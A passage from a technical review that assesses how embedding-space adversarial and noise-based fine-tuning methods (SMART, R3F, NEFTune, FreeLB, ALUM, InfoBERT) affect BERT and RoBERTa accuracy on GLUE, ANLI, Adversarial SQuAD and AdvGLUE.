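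The MNLI results fit this explanation less well. MNLI is the largest dataset, so overfitting should matter least there, yet the adversarial penalty alone accounted for 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain, or about 90 more correct answers on a development set of nearly 10,000 pairs. Jiang and colleagues also found that SMART helped RoBERTa most on the MNLI pairs where human annotators disagreed. Penalizing abrupt changes in the output may keep the model from becoming overconfident on borderline cases, which would help however much data there is.

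### Random noise in place of adversarial shifts

SMART's adversarial penalty requires a search for the shift that changes the output most. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept the penalty and dropped the search. Their method, R3F, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x;\theta) \,\|\, f(x+z;\theta)\big)$$

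where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the same symmetrised divergence as in SMART and $z$ is random noise. The noise has a scale of 0.00001, equal to SMART's radius. By their count, an update with R3F costs as much as four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and at least six for SMART. A variant called R4F also limits how sharply the model's final layers can react to a change.

They added a second useful control, ordinary fine-tuning with better settings. They trained for longer and applied a standard correction to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. The medians below come from ten runs with RoBERTa.

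| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa | MNLI, median | SST-2, median | CoLA, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 96.4 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary, better settings | 90.8 | 96.9 | 69.4 |
| SMART | 90.85 | 96.6 | 70.6 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 96.2 | 71.2 |
| R4F | 90.0 | 96.8 | 70.6 |

Random noise did about as well as SMART. Better settings with no noise did too, except on CoLA, where they gave about half of SMART's gain. Some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training probably came from a weak baseline.

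R3F's median on SST-2 and R4F's on MNLI are both below that of ordinary fine-tuning. These medians don't support Aghajanyan and colleagues' claim that R3F and R4F "unanimously improve" on both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison with FreeLB favours noise less than it appears to. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) excluded FreeLB and SMART from its experiments on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both. But on CoLA, R3F's score of 71.2 is the best of ten runs, while FreeLB's 71.1 is the median of five. The best median that Aghajanyan and colleagues obtained was 70.6.

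Noise can replace SMART's search, perhaps because a shift of 0.00001 is so small that its direction hardly matters. Aghajanyan and colleagues could have tested this by applying the penalty with no shift, so that the two passes differed only in their dropout masks. They varied the penalty's weight and the type of noise but kept the scale at 0.00001.

#### NEFTune

The most striking result from random noise comes from chat models. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned models such as LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, on examples of instructions and good responses. They added noise to the embeddings and changed nothing else:

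$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,U, \qquad U_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of entries in each embedding. The scaling, which comes from FreeLB's random start, gives the noise a total length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 when $\alpha = 5$. NEFTune has no gradient step and no penalty.

Jain and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, noise raised the win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. Across four training datasets, the average win rate rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

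Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune's noise with FreeLB directly. They fine-tuned the first LLaMA on a different dataset and used ChatGPT as the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning won 62.3% of comparisons, FreeLB 63.5% and NEFTune 67.5%. Out of 805 answers, FreeLB's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is about ten and NEFTune's about forty. Each figure comes from one run, and they chose among three noise levels by AlpacaEval score, so NEFTune's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. But they tuned FreeLB's settings too, and its search for damaging shifts did not improve on plain noise.

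Part of NEFTune's gain comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. On the Alpaca data, noise increased the average length of LLaMA-2's answers from 375 characters to 1,062. With LLaMA-1, asking the model trained without noise for a "long and comprehensive response" raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%, about halfway to NEFTune's 62.0%. Blocking that model from stopping early made its answers as long as NEFTune's but raised its win rate only to 38.6%. In a small blind comparison, members of the research team preferred NEFTune's answer 88 times and the ordinary model's 30 times, with 22 draws.

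NEFTune is also weak evidence about the kind of accuracy GLUE measures. Adding noise improved the way the model wrote its answers but barely changed its scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting to the wording, format and length of the training responses. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its own training data and a slightly lower loss on another instruction dataset, and it reproduced fewer of the training responses word for word. They say they have no "conclusive understanding of why NEFTune works".

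Later results partly support the overfitting explanation. *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) reports that NEFTune gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model a 55% win rate among human judges when training data was limited, but only 48% with all 4 million examples. *Retro-li* (2024) adds similar noise to a model that looks up related passages, and reports no improvement in predicting Wikipedia text once the results were averaged over seeds. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) still uses NEFTune, on a dataset of 1,693 financial sentences, and again gives less overfitting as the reason.

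#### Evidence that the direction matters

Random noise doesn't always improve accuracy as much as adversarial shifts do. In the 2016 experiments on film reviews, Miyato and colleagues found that noise on the labelled texts gave only about a sixth of the gain from adversarial training. FreeLB also scored higher when it reused one dropout mask, which makes its shifts more accurate. This should have made little difference if only the amount of disturbance mattered.

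More damaging shifts to the embeddings don't seem to raise accuracy more. FreeLB trains on milder shifts than PGD does, yet it scored higher on all eight tasks. Averaging over several shifted copies of each text may matter more than finding the most damaging one.

Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with three other gradient-based methods but not with random noise of the same length, so their experiments don't show how much of FreeLB's gain on GLUE such noise would have produced. For SMART, random noise appears to produce nearly all of the gain.

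### What fine-tuning leaves intact

A model fine-tuned on one task can lose abilities it gained in pretraining, and adversarial training may limit this loss, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call representational collapse. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained one new layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. The new layer should do well if the frozen model still holds general information about language. On every task, ordinary fine-tuning did worst and either R3F or R4F did best, with SMART in between.

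In *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021), Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang measured how much grammatical knowledge BERT loses in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on four text-classification datasets, with and without 20-step PGD, and then tested each model's grammar. One test hides a word in a sentence and checks whether the model scores the grammatical option higher, for example a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the noun it refers to. The pretrained BERT got 95.3% of these pronoun cases right. After ordinary fine-tuning to classify news topics it got 65.0%, and after adversarial fine-tuning 90.7%.

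Other tests gave similar results. A simple classifier that reads sentence structure from BERT's last layer was 79.3% accurate for the pretrained model, 66.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, and 74.2% after adversarial fine-tuning. The adversarially trained models also depended more on word order. When Ebrahimi and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences to be labeled subjective or objective, accuracy fell to 81.2% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning and 72.6% for the adversarially trained one.

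Their explanation is that a few words are enough for many classification tasks. The word "stunning" is nearly enough to classify a film review as positive, so ordinary fine-tuning lets such words dominate the model's representation of the whole sentence. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each word influences the others, and found that the influence was less concentrated after adversarial training.

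If this is right, adversarial fine-tuning may also improve robustness. Replacing "stunning" with a weaker synonym should do less damage to a model that relies on more of the sentence. But Ebrahimi and colleagues measured grammar rather than resistance to attacks, and a model that depends more on word order could be more vulnerable to edits that disrupt it.

Accuracy didn't rise in these experiments, which is a problem for the theory as an explanation of higher accuracy. With 20-step training, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, for instance 93.7% against 94.3% on news topics. The models retained more grammatical information but didn't classify any better. Grammar may help on harder tasks such as entailment, which Ebrahimi and colleagues left out to keep the analysis simple.

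The experiments also can't show that the adversarial direction is what preserves grammar. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained each model once, chose the radius by its score on one of the grammar tests, and did not try random noise. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that random noise preserved general information at least as well as SMART's search did.

### Why images lose accuracy and text gains it

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, two standard image datasets. They call it surprising that adversarial training raises accuracy on text, and they leave the explanation to future work.

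One possible reason is that the shifts in text training are too mild to reduce accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network got most of the attacked images wrong, so training had to change its behaviour on most of them. In Zhu and colleagues' stability test, the worst shift near a typical text lowered the ordinary RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer by about one percentage point on MRPC, and by less than a tenth of a point on RTE and CoLA. Training on such small shifts requires little change in the model's behaviour, so it sacrifices little accuracy.

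Researchers in the two fields also choose the radius differently. Mądry and colleagues started from a set of changes that an image attacker might make, and accepted the loss of accuracy that came with protecting against them. Zhu and colleagues kept whichever radius scored best, so they would have discarded a larger one that lowered accuracy. A method tuned this way will nearly always appear to improve accuracy, or at least not to harm it.

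Adversarial training on text does lower ordinary accuracy when its region is large enough to contain real word swaps. Dong and colleagues trained BERT on synonym hulls, which made it much more robust but lowered its accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews by about 15 points. That looks much more like the pattern in images.

Mildness is probably only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues made BERT far more resistant to synonym swaps by moving synonyms closer together in the embedding table, and accuracy fell by about one point. Ebrahimi and colleagues' models lost a little accuracy at radii of 0.1 to 0.4, about the same as FreeLB's, though their 20 steps probably found more damaging shifts than FreeLB's two or three. Adversarial training improved accuracy on handwritten digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy on images.

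A direct test would fine-tune one model at a series of radii, from SMART's 0.00001 up to the distance between synonyms, and plot its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack at each. Zhu and colleagues report only the best radius for each task, so their results don't show at what radius accuracy would begin to fall.

### What a higher score implies about attacks

A gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence of robustness because, on the results so far, it would be almost as likely without robustness. Noise of 0.00001 raises GLUE scores about as much as SMART does, but it has no obvious way to protect against a word swap, which moves an embedding thousands of times further. NEFTune's noise is much larger, but Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples and found that, at every noise level they used, each shifted embedding was still closest to its own token.

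Clean accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that PGD training with a small radius made BERT more accurate on ordinary film reviews but also made TextFooler attacks on it succeed more often.

The gains in clean accuracy are also tiny next to the accuracy lost to attacks. A model's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy, but an attack such as TextFooler leaves an ordinary BERT so far below that limit that raising the limit by a point or two makes little difference.

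## Results on test sets written by people to mislead models

The SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT papers support their robustness claims with scores on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool a model. The ALUM and InfoBERT papers also use Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the passage each question is about. Embedding-space training usually raises scores on these sets by one to five points. The examples are very different from word swaps and typos, so it isn't obvious that a higher score means a model is harder to attack.

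### How people wrote ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to find a model's mistakes. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither), then tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. At least two other people checked the label of every statement that fooled the model.

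In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote the false statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model classified it as following from the passage.

Nie and colleagues trained a new target model for each round, partly on the examples from earlier rounds:

| Round | Target model | What the target was trained on | Source of passages | Statements that fooled the target and passed checking | Training examples | Test examples |
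|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 16,946 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus FEVER (claims paired with evidence) and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 45,460 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to guides | 8.6% | 100,459 | 1,200 |

The training sets include statements that failed to fool the target model, but the test sets contain only statements that fooled it. The round 1 target therefore scores zero on its own test set. Random guessing would score 33%, because the three labels are equally common.

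Most of the questions are hard because they require reasoning. Nie and colleagues categorised 500 development examples from each round and found that 58% depended on outside facts or further reasoning and 27% on numbers, such as working out someone's age from dates. Only 22% involved word meanings, such as synonyms and antonyms. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later categorised all three development sets in more detail in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

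### Models trained on ANLI

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with SMART on either ANLI alone or ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and FEVER combined. The table gives their models' accuracy on the ANLI test set alongside Nie and colleagues' scores for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training data | Fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
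| All four datasets | SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| ANLI only | Ordinary | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| ANLI only | SMART | 72.4 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 56.9 |

The 53.7 is probably a misprint. Weighting the scores on the three rounds by number of test examples gives 55.0, and the same calculation reproduces the overall score of every other model in Nie and colleagues' main table. If 55.0 is correct, SMART's gain with all four datasets is 2.1 points, or about 66 more correct answers out of 3,200.

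The text of the SMART paper reports a gain of 7.4 points on the test set, and Liu and colleagues report 7.3 for ALUM. Both figures appear to use a baseline of 49.7, which is RoBERTa's score on only the test examples written by workers who contributed no training data. The SMART and ALUM scores cover the whole test set, so these comparisons aren't valid.

SMART's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is larger, at 5.0 points, when the model is trained on ANLI alone. Adding the other three datasets improves ordinary fine-tuning by about three points but barely improves SMART. As on SNLI, SMART helps more when there is less training data.

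#### Gains by round

With all four datasets, SMART's entire net gain comes from round 3. The next table shows the change in each round for several methods, relative to ordinary training of the same model. Wang and colleagues ran FreeLB and InfoBERT themselves. ALUM on BERT-base is compared with the BERT that had longer ordinary pretraining.

| Model | Method | Overall score | Round 1 (target BERT) | Round 2 (target RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target RoBERTa) |
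|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 56.2 | −0.5 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | SMART | 57.1 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +5.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | ALUM | 57.0 | −1.5 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT | 57.3 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 58.3 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +5.4 |
| BERT-large | FreeLB | 50.2 | +2.9 | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT | 50.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
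| BERT-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 51.2 | +5.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| BERT-base | ALUM | 50.1 | +3.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

RoBERTa and BERT each gain most in the round or rounds that targeted them. This is probably because a test set made from one model's mistakes is unusually hard for very similar models. Any change that makes RoBERTa behave less like the target can then raise its score, even if new examples would mislead the changed model just as easily. XLNet, another model from 2019, did worse than RoBERTa in round 1 but better in rounds 2 and 3.

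This pattern is only suggestive. All the RoBERTa rows share one baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance could exaggerate the pattern. On the development sets, RoBERTa again gains most in round 3, but the pattern for BERT is much less clear.

#### Clues in the wording

Models trained on ANLI can also learn how its writers tend to phrase true and false statements. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the statements without their passages. It still scored 49.7% in round 1, 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3. In the last two rounds, including the passages improved accuracy by less than three points.

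Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the test sets are very hard, which is probably right. But it also means a gain of a few points could come from picking up these clues more efficiently. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on examples by writers whose work it had not trained on, about five points below its overall score, which suggests that familiarity with the writers helps somewhat.

### Models that never saw ANLI

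A better test of robustness is to leave ANLI out of the training data, since defenders rarely have thousands of examples of the attack they will face. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on SNLI and MNLI only, with these results on the ANLI test set:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
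| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT | 47.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.0 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| BERT-large | FreeLB | 22.2 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT | 26.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 25.9 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

FreeLB raised each model's score by about one point. Without any training on shifted embeddings, InfoBERT scored higher than FreeLB, and adding FreeLB to it either made no difference or lowered the score slightly.

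All of the models scored below 33% in rounds 2 and 3, which is worse than random guessing. A model that improves from 24.8% to 31.1% may just be making the target model's mistakes less consistently, rather than understanding the questions better.

The round 1 target was a BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI, and it scored zero by design. Wang and colleagues reached 21.8% just by training another BERT-large on the same two datasets, with no defence. FreeLB added another 0.4 points.

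### Distracting sentences in Adversarial SQuAD

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles an answer but doesn't answer the question. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question by replacing words with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
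2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent tries the approved sentences (up to five) on the model under test and keeps the one that causes the worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, picks one at random and needs no access to the model.

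Jia and Liang measured performance by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. AddSent lowered the average F1 of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 questions. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because AddSent counts the worst of several attempts, which makes ordinary mistakes more likely to affect the score. With AddOneSent, people scored 89.2.

These are later F1 scores for models that did not train on distracting sentences:

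| Model | Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large | One-step shifts | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| BERT-base | Ordinary, with longer pretraining | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT-base | ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
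| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

Liu and colleagues also tested ALUM on RoBERTa-large, where it raised F1 from 72.3 to 75.5 on AddSent and from 79.3 to 81.4 on AddOneSent. (The column headings in their table appear to be the wrong way round for RoBERTa, since F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches.)

The one-step results come from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, in which Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) combined Miyato and colleagues' adversarial and virtual adversarial training. They concluded that the combination "helps little in defending against artificial adversarial examples". Because a model that reads better will make fewer mistakes on any questions, they also measured each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Training closed about 12% of that distance on ordinary SQuAD but only 6% on AddSent.

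The other results are more favourable. ALUM closed about 12% of the gap on ordinary questions, 10% on AddSent and 12% on AddOneSent, as one would expect from a model that is better at answering questions in general. FreeLB closed 5% on ordinary questions but 13% on AddSent, so it may give some extra resistance to distraction. That resistance doesn't require shifted embeddings, however, since InfoBERT without FreeLB closed 21% on AddSent and did not improve on ordinary questions.

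#### Why smoothness might not help

A successful AddSent attack exposes nearly the opposite weakness from the one embedding-space training addresses. The added sentences work because models fail to notice a difference that matters, a problem Jia and Liang call "overstability". If the question is about where Tesla moved in 1880, for instance, the added sentence might say where Tadakatsu moved in 1881. The model needs to treat the two names as different, so making it less sensitive to its input could in principle do harm.

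Yang, Cui and colleagues suggest that training on shifts also helps reading comprehension by improving the embeddings of rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, F1 rose by 0.9 points when fewer than 1% of the words were rare and by 2.2 points when more than 5% were. Distracting sentences often contain unfamiliar names, so better embeddings for rare words might also account for part of the gain on AddSent.

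FreeLB and ALUM were not trained on distracting sentences, which counts in their favour because they can't have gained their few points through the shortcuts that such training allows. When Jia and Liang trained a model on such sentences, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it fell to 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes two shortcuts such a model can take, which are to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fixed set of fake answers.

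### Text from unfamiliar sources

A robust model should also handle kinds of text missing from its training data. MNLI has one test set from the same sources as its training data and one from different sources. SMART raised BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points on the familiar sources and 1.6 on the unfamiliar ones, while ALUM's gains over the longer-pretrained BERT were 0.8 and 1.3 points, respectively. Jiang and colleagues argue that SMART reduces the problem of domain shift, though the half-point difference between its two gains is only about 50 sentence pairs.

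Wang and colleagues' experiments did not show this advantage for FreeLB. With FreeLB, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.7 points on familiar sources and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, while BERT's rose by 0.2 and 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned ALUM, which had been pretrained on Wikipedia, to find biomedical names, such as those of genes and diseases. It beat an ordinary BERT by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three datasets. Because the models were trained on biomedical examples, this tests how well they learn a new subject rather than how they handle text they weren't prepared for.

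Tests designed to expose a specific shortcut would be more informative. HANS, for example, tests whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words, and PAWS tests for a similar assumption about paraphrases. The main experiments in the SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT papers include neither.

### Whether these gains show resistance to attack

There are good reasons to take ANLI seriously. The people who wrote its examples were trying to mislead the target model, and they could see its answers and try again. They could also use any wording, not just substitutes from a fixed list of synonyms. ANLI's labels are more reliable than those of TextFooler's entailment examples, since an expert found problems with only 3–4% of ANLI's examples.

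ANLI can't test whether a model keeps its answer when someone edits a text, because its statements aren't edited versions of other statements. A model could improve on ANLI by getting better at arithmetic and still change its answer when someone replaces "film" with "movie".

Nie and colleagues' results on a separate set of entailment questions with spelling errors show that the two abilities can come apart. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI from 32.8% to about 55%, but its accuracy on the misspelled questions only went from 86.2% to 86.3%. (Nobody chose those misspellings to fool RoBERTa, so a deliberate attack would be harder.)

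Switching to a better model also raises scores on these sets more than embedding-space training does. Replacing BERT-large with RoBERTa-large raised accuracy on ANLI by nearly six points and F1 on AddSent by about twelve, while FreeLB added one to four points to either model. The difference is even larger on HellaSwag, which tests how well models predict what happens next in a described situation and which Liu and colleagues also used to measure robustness. BERT-large scored 47.3% on its test set and RoBERTa-large scored 85.2%, which ALUM raised to 85.6%.

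## Results on AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark that includes the word swaps and typos missing from ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD. The paper tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on the same wide range of attacks. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's average score from 50.21 to 53.71, FreeLB raised it only to 50.47, and InfoBERT lowered it to 46.04. The paper did not test ALUM. The benchmark's team includes people who helped develop each of the three tested methods, so it had no obvious reason to understate their robustness.

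### From attack to test example

AdvGLUE uses 14 attack methods on five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Five methods change individual words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger (used only for typos), SememePSO (which takes substitutes from a database of word meanings) and CompAttack (which combines the other kinds of change). Three methods rewrite sentences, and two add irrelevant text, such as a web address or "and true is true". The last four are sources of human-written or template-based examples, including ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD.

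The team ran its automatic attacks against three models, called surrogates: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. It kept an example that fooled one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. The team then discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Each remaining example entered the benchmark only if at least four of five crowdworkers gave it its original label.

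These filters removed 90% to 95% of the successful word-level attacks. The table shows the percentage removed at each step, averaged over the five word-level methods.

| Task | Did not fool all three surrogates | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
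| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The table doesn't support this, because most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. Annotators rejected between 53% (SST-2) and 71% (MNLI) of the examples they saw, which is still a poor result for the attacks. Typos did much better than synonyms. On SST-2, annotators rejected 22% of TextBugger's typo-based examples and 63% of TextFooler's synonym-based ones.

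Some bad examples got through anyway. In one example in the paper, the question "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" was changed to "You can learn MMA at 24?", and the model must judge whether this is equivalent to "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The official label is still "not equivalent", so a model that calls the two questions equivalent is marked wrong for what looks like the right answer.

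The team did not apply the filters to the distracting additions or the human-written examples, because it considered them valid already. These two groups make up about a third of the 4,978 test examples.

### Average scores

The scores below are percentages. The MNLI column averages two test sets, and the QQP column averages accuracy and F1. The last row shows the score from always answering with the task's most common label, calculated from the number of test examples with each label.

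| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.21 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 92.6 | 53.71 | 50.9 | 40.8 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.47 | 61.7 | 29.6 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 36.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.04 | 47.6 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 42.4 |
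| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.68 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| BERT-large, SMART | 85.7 | 30.29 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 28.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.86 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Most common label every time | – | 50.1 | 58.5 | 37.9 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 35.2 |

Choosing a better model helped far more than robust training did. DeBERTa, a successor to RoBERTa, scored seven points higher without robust training than RoBERTa did with SMART. On BERT, SMART lowered the average score by 3.4 points.

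SMART's gain on RoBERTa comes entirely from two tasks, and mostly from RTE, where its score rose by 25 points. RTE has only 304 of the 4,978 examples, but each task counts for a fifth of the average. On the other four tasks, SMART averaged 1.9 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. The SMART model was also 4.4 points more accurate on ordinary RTE examples, so part of the gain may just come from the model being better at the task.

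FreeLB raised RoBERTa's overall score only slightly, but changed its scores on some tasks a lot. They rose by 17 points on RTE and 10 on QNLI, and fell by 16 on MNLI and 13 on QQP. The falls don't seem to come from failed training runs, since the FreeLB model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered MNLI and QQP examples.

InfoBERT may well have had a failed run on RTE, where its accuracy on ordinary examples was 74.0%, against 86.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing its AdvGLUE score on RTE with RoBERTa's would still give it an average of only 47.2. The paper lists only a batch size and a learning rate for InfoBERT, so it is unclear whether this version also trained on FreeLB's embedding shifts.

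The comparison probably favours the defences because the team tuned them more. It searched over settings for SMART and reported the best result, and it tried every combination of settings in FreeLB's published code. The ordinary RoBERTa used the same settings for every task, apart from the batch size.

### Scores by kind of attack

If training on shifted embeddings protects against text edits, it should help more with one-for-one word swaps than with typos and rewritten sentences, which often change the number of tokens. The paper's scores for each attack, averaged over the tasks that attack covers, allow a rough check of this.

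| Kind of attack | Examples | RoBERTa | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT | BERT | SMART on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 431 | 56.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 324 | 60.5 | 65.1 | 52.9 | 59.0 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| Words from a database (SememePSO) | 496 | 49.8 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 45.2 |
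| Combined changes (CompAttack) | 362 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| *Average of the five word-level kinds* | 2,546 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 52.3 | 55.4 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Rewritten sentences | 672 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| Distracting additions | 1,013 | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 16.6 |
| Negation and time (CheckList) | 303 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 8.2 |
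| Numerical reasoning (StressTest) | 194 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 | 23.2 | 18.6 |
| ANLI | 193 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 57 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 | 43.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

SMART on RoBERTa fits the prediction fairly well. It gains 4.6 to 12.8 points on the three kinds of word swap and less than one point on typos. However, SMART shifts embeddings thousands of times less than a word swap does, so it would be surprising if these shifts caused the gains. Also, if the 25-point gain on RTE was spread evenly over the attacks, RTE accounts for about five of SMART's six points on word-level attacks. On BERT, SMART helped against TextFooler but made the model slightly worse against the other four word-level attacks.

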